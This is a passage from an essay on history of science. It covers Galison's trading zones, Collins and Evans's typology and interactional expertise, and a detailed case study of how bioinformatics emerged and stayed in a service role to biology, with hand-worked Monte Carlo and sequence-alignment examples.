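# Historical trading zones that did or did not become disciplines, and what they suggest for AI safety

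## What a trading zone is and when it has become a discipline

A trading zone is a setting in which groups with different methods and meanings coordinate locally on shared work without agreeing on the broader picture. The historian of physics Peter Galison introduced the term to explain how theorists, experimenters and instrument builders cooperate, although they train and publish separately and sometimes disagree about what exists. Other scholars have since applied it to almost any research that crosses departmental lines. A few trading zones have become disciplines, which are fields that train, examine, publish and hire their own members by their own standards. Most have either continued to depend on their host disciplines, the established disciplines that their people come from and that may still employ and judge them, or dissolved when the war or grant that supported them ended.

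One plausible explanation for the different outcomes is that a trading zone becomes a discipline when its groups depend on the same instrument, somebody pays for posts that span two disciplines, and each group needs the common problem solved. Bioinformatics, cognitive science, nanotechnology, and science and technology studies are useful for testing this explanation because they developed differently. The explanation is also relevant to AI safety, the research that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, because AI safety researchers also come from several disciplines.

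### How physicists cooperate without agreeing

The logical positivists of the 1920s and 1930s hoped that all scientists could share a language of observation. Thomas Kuhn and other critics in the 1950s and 1960s replied that theory shapes all observation, so people on either side of a change in theory can no longer fully translate each other's terms, a problem Kuhn called incommensurability. Galison pointed out in *Trading Zone* that experimenters often experienced no such break. Spectroscopy and measurements of specific heat carried on in 1926 and 1927 while quantum mechanics overturned existing theory. He concluded that twentieth-century physics had at least three subcultures (theory, experiment and instrument building), each with its own journals, conferences and standards of proof, and each changing at its own pace.

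This made the puzzle worse, as Galison admits in *Trading with the Enemy*. If theorists and experimenters were that separate, the failure of translation that Kuhn had found between successive periods should also occur between two people in the same building. Galison writes that he had hoped for something like a layered stone wall but had got plywood that was coming apart.

A dispute over the electron's mass in the early 1900s suggested that physicists whose theories use different concepts can still agree on what would test them. Max Abraham and Hendrik Lorentz both thought that the mass came entirely from the electron's own electromagnetic field, but Abraham took the electron to be a rigid sphere and Lorentz thought it flattened as it moved. Albert Einstein built his theory on clocks and rulers and made no such assumptions. On Kuhn's account, the three men were talking about different quantities.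 Yet when Walter Kaufmann and Alfred Bucherer measured the mass by deflecting fast electrons with electric and magnetic fields, all three accepted that the results bore on their theories. Lorentz thought at one point that Kaufmann's data had refuted him. Einstein doubted how well Kaufmann had done the experiment, but never its relevance. The three theorists' agreement extended only to photographic plates, copper tubes and field strengths.

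Anthropologists knew this pattern from trade, where two peoples can agree on the terms of an exchange while attaching quite different meanings to the goods. They also knew that regular trade tends to produce new languages. A pidgin is a working language for limited exchange, with a small vocabulary and simplified grammar drawn from at least two other languages. A creole is a pidgin that has developed enough for newcomers to learn it from the start, as children learn a native language. Galison applied both words to science and extended "language" to include diagrams, calculating rules, computer code and even pieces of equipment.

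One of his examples is a pair of textbooks on quantum field theory that James Bjorken and Sidney Drell published in the 1960s, one for experimenters and the other for theorists. The experimenters' volume gives rules for drawing a diagram of a particle collision and turning it into a number, and leaves out most of the proofs. Even the central symbol has a different meaning in each volume. For the experimenters it stands for the wave function of a single particle, while for the theorists it is an operator that creates and destroys particles at each point in space and time. Both sets of readers can still work out how a photon recoils from an electron and get the same answer.

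### Radar: a language built under pressure

Galison's main case is the Radiation Laboratory, or Rad Lab, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from late 1940. It was set up to build working radar using a new British source of microwaves. The staff began in one room, with a corner or bench for each part of a radar set: the modulator that supplied pulses of power, the magnetron that turned them into microwaves, the antenna, the receiver and the display. Physicists and electrical engineers sat at neighbouring desks. Theoretical physicists at first had no desks and came in as consultants.

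Neither group could do the work with what it already knew. The engineers had a quick algebra for circuits, but it failed for microwaves, which are about as long as ordinary electrical components, so the components radiate the energy away. The physicists could describe a microwave in a metal pipe with Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism. But every bend and junction in the pipe was a new and difficult problem, and designers needed answers quickly.

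Julian Schwinger, a theorist at the laboratory, started with the physicists' approach, deriving practical rules from Maxwell's equations. Later in the war he adopted a technique from the engineers, the equivalent circuit. To predict how a loudspeaker will behave in a larger system, an engineer replaces it on paper with a few electrical components that would give the same output for the same input, rather than modeling its moving cone. Schwinger did this for junctions in microwave pipes. He calculated only the voltages and currents that emerged far from the junction and summarized everything that happened inside it in a few numbers, which engineers could use in ordinary circuit algebra.

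Galison insists that this was not translation, since the new terms had belonged to neither group before. His summary in *What can particle physicists count on?* (Galison, 1999) is that the physicists supplied most of the vocabulary and the engineers the grammar, meaning the rules for combining terms. By the end of the war the result was recognisable as a new field, microwave physics. The laboratory's staff had begun turning their methods into seminars and then courses. The pidgin became a creole when students after the war could, in Galison's phrase, "grow up 'in'" microwave electronics without first becoming field theorists or radio engineers.

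The exchange also changed the theorists. After the war Schwinger worked on quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, whose calculations kept producing infinities. He again set aside what no experiment could probe, the details of very high-energy processes, and absorbed their effects into a few measured quantities, a procedure called renormalization. The evidence for a link with radar is suggestive rather than conclusive, since it consists of Schwinger's own later testimony and Galison's reading of his wartime work. Still, it is some evidence that the stronger party in an unequal trade can adapt too, because the physicists ran the radar programme and had far more prestige.

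### Monte Carlo: agreement on how, none on what

The second case began at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. To design a bomb, physicists had to know what happens to neutrons deep inside a mass of uranium or plutonium. Experiments could not show this in enough detail, and no one could write down a solution to the equations. The hydrogen bomb was even harder, because no laboratory could reproduce matter at a hundred million degrees. Stanislaw Ulam, John von Neumann, Nicholas Metropolis and others therefore turned to random sampling on the first electronic computers, a method Metropolis named Monte Carlo. Galison traces the method from weapons work to general use in science in *Computer Simulations and the Trading Zone*.

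A small example that can be worked by hand illustrates the principle. In it, a neutron that meets a nucleus bounces off with probability 0.5, is absorbed with probability 0.3, and splits the nucleus with probability 0.2. We can estimate the share of neutrons that eventually split a nucleus by using a stream of digits, such as the decimals of π. A digit from 0 to 4 stands for a bounce, and the next digit then gives the same neutron's next encounter. Digits 5 to 7 stand for absorption, and 8 and 9 for a split. The digits 1, 4, 1, 5 therefore describe a neutron that bounces three times and is then absorbed. The next digit, 9, describes one that splits a nucleus at once, and 2, 6 describes one that bounces once and is absorbed. The first eighteen decimals give ten neutrons, five of which split a nucleus, so the estimate is 0.5.

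The exact share in this toy case is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4, because bounces only delay the outcome. The typical error of an estimate from *n* neutrons is √(0.4 × 0.6 / *n*), which is about 0.15 for ten neutrons and 0.005 for ten thousand. In a real weapon, the sampling procedure still works but no simple formula does, because the probabilities vary with the neutron's speed and with the material, which is itself moving.

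The decimals of π are not random, because they are the same every time. Von Neumann's numbers had the same problem. He squared an eight-digit number, kept the middle eight digits, squared those, and so on. He joked that anyone who made random numbers by arithmetic was living in sin, but he required only that a few thousand of them pass for random. Speed was a more serious obstacle. According to Galison's reconstruction of von Neumann's 1949 figures, one person calculating by hand would have needed about 211 years to simulate a single hydrogen explosion.

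The people who took up the method disagreed about what it was. Gilbert King, an industrial chemist, held that nature is fundamentally random, so a simulation copies it directly while a differential equation describes it only indirectly. Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation regarded a run as a mathematical experiment, which needed an error estimate like any other experiment. A programmer at the British weapons establishment considered it one more numerical technique. Statisticians thought they had known it for years. The applied mathematicians John Hammersley and Keith Morton called it a last resort in 1954 and wanted to use as little randomness as possible. Users of the method tracked errors as experimenters do but used no apparatus, and physicists kept arguing over whether the work was theory or experiment.

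Everyone learned to generate passable random numbers, fit them to the problem, and reduce the error with tricks such as sending extra simulated neutrons towards the part of a reactor shield where people stand, then correcting for the bias. A chemist and a nuclear physicist could discuss these steps without agreeing on what they meant, and the work did not suffer. As Galison puts it, "Practice proceeded while interpretation collapsed." He says that by the 1960s the pidgin had become a creole, with its own journals, experts and research problems that did not have to be justified by their use to another discipline.

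However, he also records that physicists were still arguing decades later over whether a student who had "only" simulated an experiment deserved a doctorate, and that programmers were marginal among both theorists and experimenters, even though everyone needed them. A group can therefore have a full language of its own and still depend on others for degrees and standing.

### Zones that work and stay zones

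Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, and Michael Gorman of the University of Virginia thought Galison had described only one of several kinds of trading zone. They published a typology in 2007, then restated and extended it in *Trading zones revisited* (2017). It classifies trading zones by how much coercion lies behind the cooperation and by whether the groups end as one homogeneous culture or remain heterogeneous.

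| | Homogeneous in the end | Heterogeneous in the end |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | *Inter-language*: the groups develop a new common language, as in biochemistry | *Fractionated*: the groups share only an object, or only a way of talking |
| **Coerced** | *Subversive*: one group's language overwhelms the other's | *Enforced*: an elite keeps its expertise closed, and the others deliver what it asks for |

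Only the inter-language zone leads towards a new discipline. In a fractionated zone, the groups may share what sociologists call a boundary object, which each uses in its own way. Amateur naturalists in California gathered specimens that professionals in several fields studied for different purposes. This worked well but did not create a discipline, since, in Galison's words, "a collection is not a discipline." In an enforced zone, most participants need not understand the project. A contractor can install a seismometer beside a gravitational-wave detector without knowing that the detector exists. The service role is a milder and very common version of this, in which one group supplies techniques to another that sets the questions and takes most of the credit.

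*Complex Systems Science* (2012), a study of how disciplines connect through shared references, says that a trading zone's pidgin becomes a creole and starts an autonomous culture only "in rare cases", but it gives no count. According to the reading of the typology in *Conceptual development in interdisciplinary research* (2012), the usual route to such a culture starts in a fractionated zone. People get interested in each other's work and learn to talk about it, and if the collaboration deepens, their cultures slowly converge.

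Convergence does not guarantee a new discipline either. Before anyone had detected a gravitational wave, the physicists searching for them had to agree with astronomers on when to send out an alert, so that telescopes could turn towards the source. Some physicists spent time among astronomers and learned to predict how they would react to a proposal. Astronomers objected to the word "observatory" in the name of LIGO, the American detector project, because they considered it a physics experiment. Once the detections came, that objection no longer held, and Collins and colleagues expected the two communities to merge. Gravitational-wave physics would then be part of astronomy, and the trading zone would disappear despite its scientific success. This outcome is absorption, in which a host discipline takes over a zone's people, topics or journals.

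The same paper distinguishes multidisciplinary work, which sets several disciplines side by side, from interdisciplinary work, which integrates their concepts and methods. Funders often use the two words interchangeably. Collins and colleagues are pessimistic about multidisciplinary work. Somebody has to understand every contribution to fit them together, and few managers can, though funders tend to assume the contributions will fit together easily. Their evidence is thin, as they have no worked example of such a project, but an experience of their own points the same way. They hired a software firm to write a program for their experiments, and the firm charged extra for anything not in the original specification. They ended up employing a programmer, who joined the research team and could learn what they needed.

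The Rad Lab does not fit the typology well. The war brought its physicists and engineers together, so the zone was hardly voluntary, yet the language they developed belonged to both groups. It seems better to ask separately who forced people to work together and who decided how they would communicate. Being forced to work together may even help a creole develop.

### Speaking a specialty and practising it

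Interactional expertise is the ability to speak a specialty's language competently without being able to do its work. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work and add to it. Collins, a sociologist, arrived at the distinction through his own fieldwork among gravitational-wave physicists, which began in the mid-1990s and lasted years. He could not have built their detectors, but he found himself joining in their technical arguments. In 2000 he argued heatedly with LIGO's director, Barry Barish, over whether the team understood the noise in its 40-metre prototype well enough to build detectors four kilometres long.

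On this basis, Collins and Evans (2015) claim in *Expertise Revisited I* that somebody who has learned only the language of a practice could, in principle, become so fluent that no test conducted in words would tell them apart from a practitioner. They did not quite believe this themselves, and in 2007 began tests in which blind people tried to pass as sighted in conversation, expecting to find a limit to this fluency. To their surprise, they did not find one. They concede that the claim is hard to prove or refute, because a tester would have to know that the person had learned from talk alone.

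CoLab's *Interactional Expertise*, a summary from Katie Plaisance's research group at the University of Waterloo, objects that Collins and Evans define interactional expertise too narrowly. If outsiders must sound like conventional experts to qualify, the test excludes the people whose unusual knowledge the concept was meant to legitimize. Galison accepts that the phenomenon exists but thinks it is more limited than Collins believes. In his view, the sociologist has learned the simplified talk that physicists use over lunch, which is a real skill but leaves out the mathematics and the hardware.

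Collins and Evans think that interactional expertise is parasitic, meaning that a speaker's grasp of the language decays without regular contact with people who do the work. If so, a trading zone can rely on interactional expertise as long as its members stay in regular contact with the host disciplines. But a discipline needs contributory expertise of its own, because somebody has to train and examine newcomers in work that no host discipline already examines.

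### Four tests and three conditions

Galison treats separate meetings, journals and exchanges of draft papers as signs of a separate community. These signs are useful, but a group can have all of them without being a discipline. Theoretical and experimental physicists each have them, and many universities admit graduate students as one or the other. Still, nobody treats experimental physics as a discipline apart from physics, and the obvious reason is that the same departments hire both.

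The sociologist Andrew Abbott argued in *Chaos of Disciplines* (2001) that American disciplines last because they organise both hiring across the country and teaching within each university. A historian who changes jobs moves to another history department, and each university has a fairly standard set of departments teaching the degrees students expect. Departments train doctoral students because departments elsewhere will hire them, and a university that closed a standard department would cut itself off from that labour market and leave a gap in its teaching. Interdisciplinary centres mostly lack this double support. They form around problems, which far outnumber the departments any university could have, and their staff usually rely on a host discipline for promotion. Abbott based his argument on American universities, so it may fit less well where a ministry creates posts or where many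 researchers work in companies.

Abbott's and Galison's accounts together suggest four tests of whether a trading zone has become a discipline. A field can pass only some of them, and the results can differ between countries.

| Test | A field passes if | It is not enough that |
|---|---|---|
| Own degrees | universities award doctorates in the field's name, and its members examine them | a host discipline offers an option or a certificate |
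| Own journals and conferences | members referee the work by their own standards | host journals print special issues |
| Own jobs | employers advertise lasting posts in the field, and its members judge who gets them | people do the work while a host department decides on promotion |
| Agreed core curriculum | separate programmes teach largely the same basics | each programme teaches what its founders happened to know |

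The three conditions are proposed causes of the outcomes that the tests describe. A shared instrument is a device, database, program or technique that several groups need and none can replace alone, such as the computers used for Monte Carlo simulations. A hybrid position is a paid post or fellowship whose funder expects the holder to work in two disciplines and evaluates them on that work. Groups have common stakes when each needs the same problem solved for its own reasons, so each would lose something by withdrawing.

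Common stakes can be less grave than a war. Around 1990, mathematicians and string theorists (physicists who model particles as tiny vibrating strings) both calculated how many curves of a certain kind fit on a certain surface. The physicists got 317,206,375 and the mathematicians 2,682,549,425. The mathematicians later found an error in their computer program, and their corrected figure matched the physicists'. At that point, Galison says, the two groups had only a single number in common. The mathematicians wanted to know how outsiders had found a shortcut to results that had taken them decades, and the physicists wanted to understand the strange spaces their strings occupied. Joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed.

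The explanation becomes circular if the same fact counts as both a cause of a field becoming a discipline and evidence that it has become one. A professorship, for example, could be counted both as a hybrid position and as one of the field's own jobs. It is a hybrid position if two existing disciplines still have a say in judging its holder, and the field's own job if the field decides. Similarly, a tool that every programme teaches may be a shared instrument, and so a possible cause, or just part of the agreed curriculum, and so a result. Dates help with both problems, because a condition can count as a cause only if it was in place before the field passed the test in question.

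The explanation must also be falsifiable. If a field passes the four tests without one of the three conditions, that condition is not necessary. The conditions are not sufficient if a zone had all three for a long time and remained a zone. Monte Carlo appears to be an example of this second problem. It had indispensable, expensive computers, weapons money that paid mathematicians to work on physics, and problems that several groups badly wanted solved. It gained journals and experts, but universities generally do not have departments of Monte Carlo, and students learn the method while earning degrees in physics, statistics or engineering.

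Galison himself speculates that a pidgin is more likely to last when three or more languages feed into it, because no single group can then easily absorb it back into its own language. This rival conjecture will be hard to rule out with four historical cases, because even three yes-or-no conditions allow eight combinations, and four cases can cover at most half of them.

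## Bioinformatics and its service role in biology

Bioinformatics uses computing and statistics to store, compare and interpret biological data, especially DNA and protein sequences. It looks like the best case for the three conditions. Nearly every molecular biologist came to need its databases, several funders paid people to work across biology and computing, and the Human Genome Project gave biologists and computing specialists a problem that neither could solve alone. The field also gained journals, conferences, a society and degrees. Yet British bioinformaticians complained to sociologists in the 2000s that biologists still decided what their work was for and often treated them as technicians.

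### From a printed atlas to public databases

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its sequence is their order. Frederick Sanger worked out the sequence of insulin in the early 1950s. According to Scientific Computing World's *Thinking about life systematically* (2005), the protein scientist David Eisenberg dates the start of bioinformatics to that work, because it implied that each protein has one definite sequence.

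Comparing proteins requires many sequences in one place. Margaret Dayhoff, a chemist at the National Biomedical Research Foundation in Maryland, began to collect them. Laboratory methods at the time yielded short overlapping fragments, and she had helped to write programs that pieced them together. In 1965 she, Richard Eck and Robert Ledley produced the first computer-based sequence collection, though they published it as a printed book, the *Atlas of Protein Sequence and Structure*.

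Faster methods for reading DNA arrived in the late 1970s, and a printed book could not keep up. In 1980 the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), an intergovernmental institute with its main site in Heidelberg, set up a Data Library, which it calls the world's first central store of DNA sequences. EMBL dates its own founding to 4 July 1974. *Inscribing a Discipline*, by the sociologists Lewis and Bartlett, dates it to April 1982, but that is probably when the library was first released to the public. The United States followed in 1982 with GenBank, funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

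These databases raised an awkward question about credit. An experimenter might spend months on one sequence, which anyone could then use through a public collection. Strasser (2011), in *The Experimenter's Museum*, a history of GenBank's founding, places the database in both the experimental and natural history traditions, because its contents came from experiments but its curators collected and compared them as naturalists do specimens. Experimental biologists mostly rewarded people who produced new facts, so it was unclear from the beginning how much credit curators deserved for organising other people's facts.

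Database staff at first copied sequences out of journals by hand. Journals later began to require authors to deposit their sequences, and the databases became more than a supplement to the literature. In EMBL's *The first public nucleotide sequence database turns 25*, Graham Cameron, who had run the Data Library, calls them the primary record for research that produces data in bulk. By then biologists could no longer do without them, and no single laboratory could have built a replacement.

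Two permanent institutions grew up around the databases. One was the National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) in the United States, authorised by a law that the National Library of Medicine's *NLM Legislative Chronology* dates to 4 November 1988. According to the center's own history (NCBI, 2013), advocacy groups held meetings on Capitol Hill between 1984 and 1986 to persuade legislators that genomic research deserved support. In Europe, EMBL held an open competition to host a new bioinformatics institute. According to Wellcome Collection's *European Molecular Biology Laboratory*, the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, strengthened the British bid by buying the site at Hinxton, near Cambridge, where a large sequencing centre was already a tenant. EMBL's council chose Hinxton in 1992, and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EBI) opened there in September 1994 with two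 databases, a small research group and some temporary cabins. It had about 800 staff by 2019, according to EMBL.

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, made computing unavoidable. Sequencing machines read DNA in pieces of a few hundred letters, and the human genome has about three billion, so the project needed software to find the overlaps and join the pieces. Researchers then had to locate the genes. *Generations of interdisciplinarity in bioinformatics* (Bartlett, Lewis and Williams, 2016) credits the project with giving the field money, a purpose and an influx of people from many disciplines. It also credits the project with the field's first journals and conferences, which is not quite right, since *Computer Applications in the Biosciences* began publishing in 1985.

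### A sequence alignment by hand

Databases are useful to a biologist mainly because a program can search them for sequences that resemble a new one. The program compares sequences by aligning them. DNA has four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. Over many generations, copying errors change, delete and insert letters, so two genes with a common ancestor slowly diverge. An alignment places one sequence above the other, with gaps, so that letters with the same origin stand in the same column. Nobody can observe the ancestor, so the program looks for the alignment that scores best under a fixed rule.

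Suppose the rule gives +2 for two identical letters, −1 for two different letters, and −2 for a letter opposite a gap. If we line up ACGTC and AGTA from the left, only the first letters match. The next three pairs differ and the final C is opposite a gap, so the score is 2 − 3 − 2 = −3. We could try other arrangements, but even these short sequences have 681 possible alignments, and two sequences of a hundred letters have about 2 × 10⁷⁵.

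In 1970 Saul Needleman and Christian Wunsch published a way to find the best alignment without trying every possible one. The best alignment of two sequences must contain the best alignment of their beginnings, so we can fill in a table in which each cell holds the best score for the letters up to that point. To reach a cell, we can pair the two current letters (moving diagonally) or place a gap opposite either one (moving down or across). We keep the highest of the three scores.

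| | start | A | C | G | T | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **start** | 0 | −2 | −4 | −6 | −8 | −10 |
| **A** | −2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| **G** | −4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| **T** | −6 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| **A** | −8 | −4 | −3 | −2 | 2 | 3 |

In the cell where row G meets column G, pairing the two Gs adds 2 to the 0 on the upper left, which makes 2. Coming from above gives −2 − 2 = −4, and coming from the left gives 1 − 2 = −1. The cell holds the highest of the three, which is 2. The bottom right cell holds the best score for the whole pair, which is 3. Tracing back the steps that led there gives ACGTC above A–GTA, with three matches, one gap and one mismatch. For two sequences of a hundred letters, this method needs only 10,000 cells.

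A high score can also arise by chance, and it does so more often in a large database. For matches between stretches without gaps, Samuel Karlin and Stephen Altschul showed in 1990 that the expected number of chance matches scoring at least *S* is roughly

*E* = *K m n* e^(−λ*S*)

where *m* is the length of the new sequence, *n* is the total length of the database, and *K* and λ depend on the scoring rule and on how common each letter is. If the database grows a thousandfold, the same score will turn up by chance a thousand times as often. Biologists therefore needed statisticians as well as programmers to tell them which matches to believe.

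A good match suggests to the biologist what an unknown gene does. In 1983 Russell Doolittle and his colleagues found that a cancer gene carried by a monkey virus closely resembled the gene for a human growth factor. This suggested that the virus caused tumours by imitating a normal signal for cells to divide. EMBL estimates that a researcher at a computer can now find a possible function for a new gene in half an hour, which might once have taken a year.

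Computer scientists got an exactly stated problem with a provably best answer, and enough data that every gain in speed mattered. They could work on such problems without caring much about any particular gene. One mathematician and computer scientist told Lewis and Bartlett in 2004 that the beauty of the field was its differing perspectives, including the mathematical one.

The two groups also read the table differently. Biologists see a gap as an evolutionary event, while computer scientists see it as a penalty in an optimisation problem. They only have to agree on the scoring rule, which is the kind of local coordination Galison described. In 1978 Dayhoff's group produced an influential rule for proteins, with scores based on how often one amino acid had replaced another in related proteins.

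### Posts, journals and degrees

The new institutions also employed people who worked in both fields. History of Information reports that Congress placed NCBI in the National Library of Medicine partly because the library, as part of NIH, could run its own research programme in computational molecular biology. The posts at NCBI helped to improve the shared instrument through an early product, BLAST, a search program published in 1990 that runs much faster by giving up the guarantee of finding the best alignment. Its developers included Altschul, a mathematician, and David Lipman, a physician, both at NCBI, and two university computer scientists, Webb Miller and Gene Myers.

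Fellowships brought in more people. From the mid-1990s the Sloan Foundation, which had earlier paid for much of cognitive science, and the US Department of Energy jointly funded postdoctoral fellowships in computational molecular biology. These placed people with doctorates in subjects such as mathematics, physics and computer science in molecular biology laboratories for two years. The Department of Energy had an interest in the field because it was one of the two American agencies behind the Human Genome Project. NIH supported doctoral students through training grants to universities, and by the early 2000s these grants covered programmes in bioinformatics and computational biology. EMBL started an interdisciplinary postdoctoral programme in 2007, and the European Commission has co-funded it since 2009, according to EMBL.

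The field's own institutions appeared over the same years:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1985 | *Computer Applications in the Biosciences* begins publication |
| 1993 | First Intelligent Systems for Molecular Biology conference |
| 1994 | *Journal of Computational Biology* begins publication |
| 1997 | Researchers found the International Society for Computational Biology |
| 1998 | *Computer Applications in the Biosciences* becomes *Bioinformatics* |
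| Late 1990s onwards | Universities open degree programmes in bioinformatics |

The databases and alignment methods came before all of these, so the shared instrument could have helped cause every one. NCBI's research posts came too late to explain the first journal, but they preceded the conferences, the society and most of the degrees. The Sloan fellowships came later still, when the field was already organising, and could at most have helped to staff the degrees and permanent jobs. This order of events fits the explanation, but it fits equally well with a simpler one, that the rapid growth of sequence data caused both the posts and the journals.

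### What bioinformaticians told the sociologists

Lewis and Bartlett drew on two sets of interviews. In 2004 they interviewed ten people who worked in and around bioinformatics at one British university. A second project, between 2004 and 2008, added 31 interviews at five universities, as well as notes from conferences and courses. Most interviewees worked on genomes or related data at research-intensive universities, so the findings may not hold for companies, dedicated institutes or other countries.

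A biologist who managed funding at a British research council recalled that bioinformatics at first welcomed everyone and nobody wanted boundaries. Then money arrived, and people met at conferences and began to ask who was one of them. Eventually the funder faced something like an "Amalgamated Union of Bioinformaticists" that wanted its own budget, which he found faintly comic. He also reported that biologists on review panels saw no experiments in bioinformatics proposals and asked why a biology budget should pay for them.

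People working in bioinformatics disagreed about whether it was a discipline. A bioinformatician in a biology department thought it was an aspect of biology, and a research fellow called it a subset of every discipline. A reader with a background in computer science said it counted as a discipline only when somebody invented new statistical or computational methods, and was otherwise a service.

How biologists used bioinformatics seems to have mattered more than how anyone defined it. One bioinformatician said that biologists would probably call the field a discipline if asked, but that 90% of those he had dealt with used it as a service, whether they knew it or not. The figure is only his impression. A doctoral student said that biologists would ask him to find a gene in their data, while he wanted to develop software that would let them do it themselves. Some interviewees had begun to distinguish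 "bioinformaticians", who use the tools or run analyses for others, from "bioinformaticists", who develop tools or do their own research. The student had learned the distinction from his supervisor.

Biologists complained too. A lecturer in bioinformatics said that computer scientists often arrived with a favourite technique they had worked on for ten years, won money to apply it to biology, and produced nothing useful. If that is right, the two groups had less in common at stake than it seemed. Both wanted money and publications from the genome. But a computer scientist could publish a new algorithm even if biologists learned nothing from it, and then apply it to other kinds of data, while a biologist with a freezer full of samples needed the analysis.

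### How the service role perpetuates itself

*Hidden in the Middle* (Lewis, Bartlett and Atkinson, 2016) used the 31 interviews and an online survey of British academics from 2010 and 2011 to examine how bioinformaticians were credited for their work. One difficulty is that each field counts different things as achievements. A research funder explained that biologists want to be first author of a journal paper, computer scientists value invited talks and conference papers, and bioinformaticians judge one another partly by the free software they release. A biology department that hires a mixed team may therefore see half the team's output as worthless.

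In the life sciences, a paper's first author has usually done most of the work and its last author usually leads the laboratory. Bioinformaticians were often listed in between. A lecturer in systems biology pointed out that universities told staff to work in interdisciplinary teams but counted only first and last authorship for promotion and for the national research assessment, which helps decide how much money each British university receives. Another respondent said that colleagues sometimes "forgot" to list him at all. A database curator with several papers in *Nature* and *Science* had still heard that he needed to do real experiments to succeed.

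These accounts suggest a self-reinforcing process. A biologist owns the question and the samples, and a bioinformatician analyses the data. The biologist interprets the result and takes the leading author position on the paper. The bioinformatician then has a weaker record when applying for a grant, and the judging panel consists largely of biologists. Without a grant, the bioinformatician works on somebody else's, which leads to another middle authorship. This can happen even if nobody involved despises bioinformatics, although some of the people in the studies apparently did.

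Lewis and colleagues' survey invited complaints by asking an open question about the challenges facing British bioinformatics, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to answer. The researchers did not compare promotion rates or count author positions across a sample of papers. The testimony convincingly shows how the process can work, but it does not establish how often this happens.

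The studies also suggest that Britain may have had few fully hybrid positions. One senior lecturer belonged to both a mathematics and a biology department, but the research assessment classed this person as a biologist. A reader in computer science said that people who work in several disciplines have to sit on several committees, and that each discipline assumes their work is not quite real. Universities expected these people to work in two disciplines but rewarded them for only one, so the second condition was only half met.

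### Why degrees and journals did not give the field control

Lewis and Bartlett trace the service role of bioinformatics to its dependence on data that biologists produce. They borrow "inscription" from the sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar, who used it for the figures and diagrams that laboratory instruments make from physical material. In a genome project, biologists produce the primary inscriptions, such as raw sequences, and bioinformaticians turn these into secondary inscriptions that people can interpret.

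One problem with this explanation is that other groups, such as mathematicians who work on biology, also depend on data they do not produce and still have high standing. Lewis and Bartlett answer that mathematics already had its departments, chairs and prestige before it turned to biology, whereas bioinformatics arose to meet biologists' needs. Their answer implies that dependence on others' data is not enough to give a field low standing, because standing gained elsewhere can make up for it.

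Open databases weaken the argument further. The publicly funded sequencing centres agreed in 1996 to release their data within a day, and Huber, Korbel and colleagues emphasise in *Sparking a data revolution* that EMBL had opened its sequence library to all from the beginning. A bioinformatician can therefore study genomes without any biologist's permission. But biologists still control new experiments and unpublished data, and only they can do the laboratory work that would confirm a prediction. A computer scientist in the survey said that finding biologists willing to run such experiments was itself a challenge.

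Biologists' control of jobs and money seems to have mattered more. Bioinformaticians can judge one another's papers through their own journals, but they cannot make a biology department count those papers towards promotion. Conferences have even less influence over grant panels. Degrees may have strengthened the service role, because most employers who needed bioinformatics graduates were biologists. One interviewee placed people with master's degrees mainly on the service side, where they analysed data for a team rather than pursuing their own research. This fits Abbott's account, in which a discipline also needs departments that hire its graduates as colleagues.

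Disagreement inside the field made it easier for biologists to define it. In 2000 an NIH committee adopted a definition of bioinformatics that included almost any use of computers to acquire, store, analyse or display biological, medical or behavioural data. Because this definition excluded hardly anybody, bioinformaticians could not easily argue that only they should judge the field's work. However, the causation could also run the other way, and bioinformaticians may have disagreed because some worked in biology departments and others in computing departments. The interviews cannot separate these two possibilities.

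Not everyone wanted independence, either. The mathematician who valued the field's differing perspectives worried that a single professional identity would narrow it. Many biologists were glad to have bioinformatics as a service, since they had neither the time nor the training to do the analysis themselves. Lewis and Bartlett borrow two terms from the sociologist Ruth McNally to describe views of this arrangement. "Black box optimists" think that hiding the statistics inside reliable programs, or delegating them to specialists, frees biologists to get on with biology. "Black box pessimists" answer that a scientist who does not understand the algorithm cannot tell when its result is wrong. A molecular biologist in the study admitted that he used the programs without knowing what the algorithms were.

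The pessimists have a good point about research that depends on unusual methods, but it would be unreasonable to ask every biologist to master every program. Somebody has to do the routine work, and the service role is not in itself bad for science. It becomes a problem when people trained for independent research can find only service work, or when those best able to improve the methods lack the time or money.

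### Whether the field has grown up

Scientific Computing World reported around 2005 that Janet Thornton, then the EBI's director, believed that bioinformatics had come of age. By 2004, the field's main international conference had moved beyond sequences. Its sessions on sequence analysis were less popular than the organisers expected, while delegates crowded into a small room to hear about text analysis and the formal vocabularies that databases use. Researchers were also arguing over whether systems biology, which models how many molecules act together, was part of bioinformatics or a separate discipline, which suggests that bioinformatics already had some territory of its own.

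If bioinformatics had a service role because the field was young, its younger members should see the field differently. Bartlett and colleagues tested this with the 2010–2011 survey. They invited about a thousand people at research-intensive British universities, and 326 completed it. The respondents selected themselves, so the percentages describe only them, not British bioinformatics as a whole.

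About 48% of respondents agreed that bioinformatics was a distinct discipline, and 27% disagreed. The paper reports the same totals for the statement that it was a service. That may be a coincidence or an error, but the two statements are compatible, and some respondents may have agreed with both. More tellingly, about 61% chose bioinformatics as a description of their own work, but only 21% said it was the main focus of their department or centre, compared with 31% for biology.

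Junior respondents were more likely to call the field a discipline. The survey used a nine-step scale from doctoral student to professor, and each step up lowered the odds of stronger agreement by about a tenth. Other things being equal, a professor's odds would be a little less than half of a doctoral student's. A new generation may have grown up inside the field, or people may change their minds as they become senior and start dealing with grant panels.

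The date of a person's first degree should help separate these explanations, but it gives only weak support to the generational one. It made no clear difference to whether respondents called bioinformatics a discipline. People who graduated between 1990 and 2001, during the Human Genome Project, had about 30% lower odds of calling it a service than earlier graduates. Bartlett and colleagues treat this as significant, though it would miss the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test. Only 33 respondents graduated after 2001. Background mattered at least as much, since respondents who described their work as biology were less likely to call bioinformatics a discipline.

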